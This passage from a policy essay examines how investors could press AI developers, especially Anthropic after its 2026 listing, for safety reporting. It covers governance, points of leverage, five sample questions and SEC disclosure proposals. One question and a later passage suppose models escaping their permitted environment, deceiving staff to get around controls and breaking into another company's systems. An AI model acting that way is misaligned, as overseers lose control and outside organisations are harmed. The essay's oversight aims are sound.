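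The amendment of 10 November gave a price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares. It also described Anthropic's sale of $26 billion in non-voting Class N shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Gerke, in *Mega-Börsengang*). A few weeks earlier, public officials had objected to how little say the company's shareholders would have. No report describes a change to the founders' control, a new safety plan or a commitment to delay anything.

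Anthropic might have answered the officials in private, and it may have been unable to say much publicly. It declined to answer Hiltzik's questions because of the "quiet period", when federal rules restrict what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. An investor who wants a public commitment may therefore do better to ask before the quiet period begins.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, five weeks after Levine's letter. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, more than it had planned and above its price range, and raised roughly $81 billion in the largest offering on record (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). Up to 20% of the shares were for individual investors (Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

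The investors who objected made no visible difference because so many others were willing to buy. Anthropic also did not need cash immediately. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, though this was much smaller than its long-term commitments.

### The case for keeping shareholders out of safety decisions

Anthropic says its structure helps it balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of everyone its conduct affects and with its purpose of developing AI for humanity's benefit. It warns investors that it may therefore make decisions that conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. The reasoning is that a developer that holds back a dangerous model loses sales to its rivals, and shareholders who could replace the board might choose directors willing to release it.

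Investors' behaviour gives this argument some support. They have rarely put frontier safety to a shareholder vote, and they competed to buy shares in a company that had just told them its products might endanger humanity. A universal owner should want more caution than an investor who owns only Anthropic, but universal owners may not hold most of the votes, and the largest American asset managers have been reluctant to use theirs on such questions.

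A company shielded from shareholders still faces commercial pressure. Anthropic was still private when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it gave competition as a reason. It also has to pay for most of its computing power even if it doesn't use it. According to 24 Chasa, around 80% of the commitments in the first public prospectus were for contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of use. Such bills give a company a strong reason to keep releasing models, even if no shareholder can tell it to.

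The argument also concerns only who makes safety decisions, so the founders could keep their 50.1% and still publish test results, incident reports and the reasons for each release. A company should find it easier to be candid if its shareholders can't punish it for what it reveals. Control is an argument against disclosure only if publishing would be dangerous, for instance because it explained how to misuse a model.

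Listing gives outside investors a few new means of pressure. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares at the offering could file a shareholder proposal after holding them for a year, in time for the 2028 annual meeting at the earliest, if the federal rule still exists. Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of those it affects. At a listed company, shareholders who together own $2 million of stock can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance those interests. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold, but the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, so a fund that only disagreed with their judgement about safety would probably lose.

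## How investor-led safety reporting by AI developers could work

No investor coalition appears to have published a complete scheme for safety reporting by AI developers, but most parts of such a scheme already exist. In the simplest design, investors would copy the mine waste campaign by asking every developer the same few factual questions, with the same deadline for answers.

| Step | How it would work | Where the idea comes from |
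|---|---|---|
| Questions | Five, on tests, thresholds, incidents, authority to stop a release, and outside checks | Partly from questions and proposals published in 2026, partly from developers' own safety frameworks |
| Sign-off | The board approves the answers and its chair signs them | Inferred from the dam campaign and British slavery statements |
| Deadline | 45 days at first, then every six months and after major events | Inferred from the dam campaign, with the event trigger from US cybersecurity rules |
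| Register | A public website with every answer, refusal and earlier version | Inferred from the dam campaign |
| Consequences | Members announce in advance what they will do about a refusal | Inferred from Votes Against Slavery |

### Five questions and two answers

Angelo Calvello's list in Institutional Investor's *AI diligence question every asset owner should be asking* already covers outside verification, failed controls and the authority to halt deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve developers. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and its comparison is a good starting point because a company can't easily object to questions about things its own framework covers. A coalition might ask:

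1. Which dangerous capabilities did you test each new model for, and under what conditions? Did you finish before staff began using the model, and before you released it?
2. Which thresholds in your safety framework did a model reach, or could you not rule out that it had reached, and what did you do? Which thresholds or commitments have you changed since your last answer?
3. How many times did a model leave its permitted environment, enter another organisation's systems or deceive staff to get around a control? How long did you take to notice, and whom did you tell?
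4. Who can stop a release over the chief executive's objection, who can overrule that person, and when has anyone used either power?
5. Which outside organisation checked these answers, what did you let it see, who paid it, and can it publish its findings without your consent?

California's law already requires large developers to publish part of what the first, second and fifth questions cover. Answers to the third and fourth would add the most new information today, and all five would matter if Congress overrode the state laws.

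Here are two invented answers to the fourth question.

| Useful | Empty |
|---|---|
| The head of safety can delay any release for 30 days. Only the board's risk committee can end a delay early, and it must record its reasons. She delayed releases in March and August, for 11 and 30 days. The committee has never overruled her. | Safety is central to every release decision. A team of senior leaders from across the company reviews each model and can take any action it considers appropriate. |

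A former employee could contradict the first answer, and a false answer could lead to a fraud claim if the company is listed. The second answer is almost impossible to disprove. A developer that has never delayed a release may have had no reason to, so investors should read this answer alongside those on thresholds and incidents.

According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic's public documents partly explain who makes its safety decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. Sharma suggests that investors ask how the board, the trust and management would settle a disagreement.

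He also wants finance chiefs to work out, before the board approves a launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That is roughly $17 billion for 90 days if the payments are evenly spread. Anthropic had several times that in cash and investments even before its November offering, so it could afford the delay. Missed sales targets and customers leaving for rivals would put more pressure on the company than these payments.

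### From the board's signature to the penalty

Directors who must sign a company's answers to investors have a reason to ask how staff arrived at them, but they usually depend on management for information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that an internal audit team could give directors more reliable assurance about controls on catastrophic risk. Such a team could check the answers before the board signs them. Its members would still be company employees, though, and would need protection from the executives whose work they examine.

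The 45 days that investors gave mining companies to respond should be long enough for AI developers, which already have their test results and incident records. A coalition could give a short extension to a company that explains which answer is missing, and record the extension in the register.

Two existing projects resemble a register. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares developers, but its reviewers turn the evidence into grades. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) draws on voluntary disclosures and includes a checklist for investors, but its case studies are of companies such as Vodafone and BASF, which mainly use AI rather than develop it. A new register could publish each company's answers in full and leave grading to others. It should also keep old answers so that readers can see when a company drops a commitment.

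Penalties are the hardest part to design. If a developer refused to report, the coalition could publicize the refusal at once. Its members could then vote against the responsible directors and, as a last step, decline to provide new money. Pension funds with small stakes would have to lead, because the SEC's 5% reporting threshold discourages the largest managers from bargaining with their votes. The coalition should ask only about past events. If it asked several developers to delay their models together, it would risk the charge of restricting output that the coal states brought against BlackRock.

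### Where investors have leverage

| Point of leverage | What investors could require | How demand for the shares weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| New share offering | Answers before the sale | Other buyers take the shares |
| Private placement | A right to information in the purchase agreement | The company chooses investors who ask for less |
| Bonds | Regular answers as a condition of the loan | The company can sell shares instead |
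| Fund agreement | A promise that the manager will ask the questions | A manager with access to a popular developer can choose its clients |
| Index rules | No entry to the index without answers | An index that leaves out a popular company may lose business |
| Votes | Votes against directors who refuse | Shareholders with large gains have less reason to oppose management |

Anthropic's listing shows how little one buyer's refusal can matter. Investors ordered several times as many shares as were on offer, and the offering covered only about 6% of the company, according to The Business Times. SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on corporate governance, wrote to prospective investors on 10 November and urged Morgan Stanley, one of the underwriters, to postpone the sale. Trading began nine days later. Underwriters are unlikely to support such a request because they earn their fees by completing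 the sale.

Investors can still approach OpenAI before it lists. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that ten state attorneys general asked the SEC in May 2026 to examine the company's filings carefully, partly because state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers". They were concerned about chief executive Sam Altman's personal investments and did not ask for safety reports. But Montana's attorney general led the group, and Montana was among the states that sued BlackRock over coal. Officials who dislike climate coalitions may therefore support a request for disclosure if it protects pensions.

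Bonds look promising because a lender's bargaining power doesn't depend on votes. Lenders can negotiate reporting duties and even vetoes at a company whose founders control every shareholder decision, and a borrower that needs to refinance has to negotiate with lenders again. AI companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds in 2026 by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, more than four times the previous year's pace, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). But bondholders mainly care about repayment, and borrowers with strong credit ratings seldom have to accept unusual terms.

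Index funds can't refuse to buy a large company in their index, because leaving it out could break their promise to match the index's return. MSCI added Anthropic to its global indices on 30 November after checking the company's total market value and the value of its freely traded shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Safety reporting was not among those criteria. The Nasdaq-100 was due to add the company on 21 December under the fast-track rules that had admitted SpaceX (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 would have to buy roughly $6 billion of the shares, according to estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). That money would go to existing shareholders rather than Anthropic, though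 the demand would support its share price.

Investors could ask the index providers to change their criteria for including companies. In 2017, S&P barred new companies with more than one class of shares from its main US indices, but it dropped the rule in 2023. Index providers can adopt such rules but may not keep them. Large asset owners have more freedom than their index managers, because trustees choose which index to track. New York City's trustees could adopt a version of the Russell 3000 without Anthropic, if they were willing to defend the difference in returns.

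Votes are the weakest of the six at founder-controlled companies. All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May 2026. At Anthropic, outside shareholders would struggle even to enforce the agreement that governs the trust. Sharma explains that to sue, they must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep that much throughout the lawsuit. At the offering price, 10% of the whole company was worth about $150 billion, close to half the assets of New York City's pension funds.

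### What differs from mines and minerals

The mining investors wrote to hundreds of companies, so a refusal stood out among many replies. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each may wait for the others to answer first. The coalition could let them agree to publish on the same day, on condition that every developer takes part. No developer would then have to fear being the only candid one, but any of them could block publication by refusing.

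Investors can also reach private and founder-controlled developers through their customers. Institutional investors own shares in most of the large companies that buy AI services, and could ask those companies to require answers from their suppliers, as electronics makers did with smelters. Sharma suggests that buyers negotiate for notice of material changes to a developer's promised protections, and for a way out of the contract. A panel at a PRI event also saw pressure on AI suppliers as a driver of better governance where regulation is absent. But no single customer can dictate terms to Anthropic, which has more than 11,900 customers that each pay over $100,000 a year and none that accounts for more than 10% of its revenue.

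Test results are hard to compare because developers test in different ways. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. If the developer allows ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two developers could therefore report 10% and 65% for equally dangerous models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies many such areas where experts have not agreed on good practice. Answers to the first sample question would show how test conditions differed, but the results would still come from different tests. An outside evaluator could also run the same test on every model, but developers might train their models to pass it, and it would soon be too easy for new models.

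Some answers could help an attacker. A mining company can safely publish the height of a dam, but an AI developer shouldn't publish the instructions that got its model to design a pathogen, or a security flaw it hasn't fixed. The developer could disclose publicly that it ran the test and whether the model reached a threshold, and show the details to an independent assessor. The assessor would confirm that the public answer was accurate and that the developer had good reason to withhold the rest. Investors would have to trust the assessor, since they couldn't see the evidence. A listed developer couldn't simply brief its biggest shareholders in private, because the SEC's Regulation FD restricts selective disclosure of material information. A fund could receive such information under a confidentiality agreement, but it might then have to stop trading the shares.

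A yearly report can be out of date within weeks, so the scheme includes updates after major events. Since 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Developers could follow a similar deadline after a serious incident or after a model reaches a threshold. But early reports will contain mistakes, and a developer can still avoid an update by deciding that a change is too small to count as a new model. The internal audit proposal recommends that outside checks vary in frequency by control, so that auditors can return more often to the controls that change fastest.

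The last difference is who suffers the harm. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) separates risks to one company, risks across a whole portfolio and effects on society or the environment. Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* applies the universal owner's argument to the first two, and says the fund must act on risks that could affect whole economies for decades. For effects on society, the coalition could invite safety researchers and affected communities to help write the questions and could make the register free to use, but it couldn't make a pension fund penalise a company over harm that costs the fund nothing.

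### Would securities disclosure do better?

A mandatory alternative would extend the rules that already govern listed companies. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 filings on AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. The filings were on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports. Of the 7,440 with enough text to classify, 67% were positive in tone and 18% negative. This is weak evidence of concealment, because most of the filings concerned commercial deals, which companies tend to describe favourably, and a small language model did the classifying.

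Their proposals are more persuasive than the count. The SEC would first explain which AI incidents are material, such as major outages, model failures that force a company to compensate customers, and significant changes to safety guardrails. It would then add an AI incident item to Form 8-K, modelled on the existing cybersecurity item, and a permanent section on AI to the annual report. Machine-readable labels would make the disclosures easier to compare. The SEC would also take enforcement action against false claims.

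Private companies would escape most of this, so the researchers want to reverse parts of the JOBS Act of 2012. Before that law, a company had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders. The law raised the threshold to either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who don't meet the SEC's wealth or income tests. Employees paid in shares don't count, and hundreds of people who invest through one special purpose vehicle can count as a single holder. The researchers would count the people behind each vehicle and limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report. SpaceX and Anthropic have listed since the researchers made this proposal, but the gap still matters for OpenAI.

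The approach works for failures that affect a company's operations, customers or finances, because those effects trigger a report. It leaves out many of the facts in the five sample questions. A developer might find that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, fix the problem quietly, and not have to report it. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) deliberately excludes such cases, arguing that stories of runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings and that competition for profit drives the risks companies should report. But a model that breaks into another company during a test is both a commercial failure and a warning about loss of control, so the two kinds of risk are hard to separate.

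Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* proposes a voluntary way to get similar information. In August 2026, the non-profit published draft recommendations for reporting on AI under existing sustainability standards. Companies could adopt them without waiting for the SEC, which is trying to repeal disclosure rules. However, the recommendations cover companies in every industry, and Partnership on AI treats system cards and incident reports as separate tools for other audiences.

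### Can investors price the risk or avoid it?

Marta Khomyn, a finance lecturer at Adelaide University, argues in the CNA commentary that disclosure works only when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it, and that they can do neither with AI. She says about 44% of an S&P 500 fund depends on AI's success. She also calls AI safety a public good, since a developer gains from moving fast but bears only a fraction of the harm if something goes wrong. She calls for government action through compulsory independent tests before release, liability for harm, and international agreement.

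Investors have no financial reason to sell a developer's shares over a risk that would wipe out every other asset too. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic employee put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Suppose investors accept a 10% chance that AI makes everything they own worthless. The expected value of a developer's shares falls by 10%, but so does that of a bakery's shares or a government bond, so investors gain nothing by selling one to buy another. If a safety report persuaded them that the chance was 20%, relative prices still wouldn't change, even if that developer had caused the increase.

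Khomyn's argument is weaker for smaller disasters, because investors can estimate what a lawsuit or a lost contract would cost and prefer the developer with better controls. The 44% figure measures exposure to AI's commercial success, which is a different risk from catastrophe. Disclosure can also help without changing share prices. Researchers used the answers about dams to show that one common design had more stability problems, and regulators could have used that finding even if no investor had sold a share. Governments would need much the same information from developers to write the rules Khomyn recommends.

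Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic rather than to the public. It mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he built with Oxfam, and have the company explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

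Of the three proposals, only this one starts from harm to outsiders. But its examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, mostly concern harms from AI in general, and Anthropic could fairly say that it didn't cause them. A register of past harms is also a poor guide to an unprecedented catastrophe. And candour carries legal risk, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

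Chakravorti's proposal has some legal support at Anthropic, which, as a public benefit corporation, must already report regularly to its shareholders. Investors could ask the company to answer the five questions in that report and publish it. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations without this duty, so any such report from them would be entirely voluntary.
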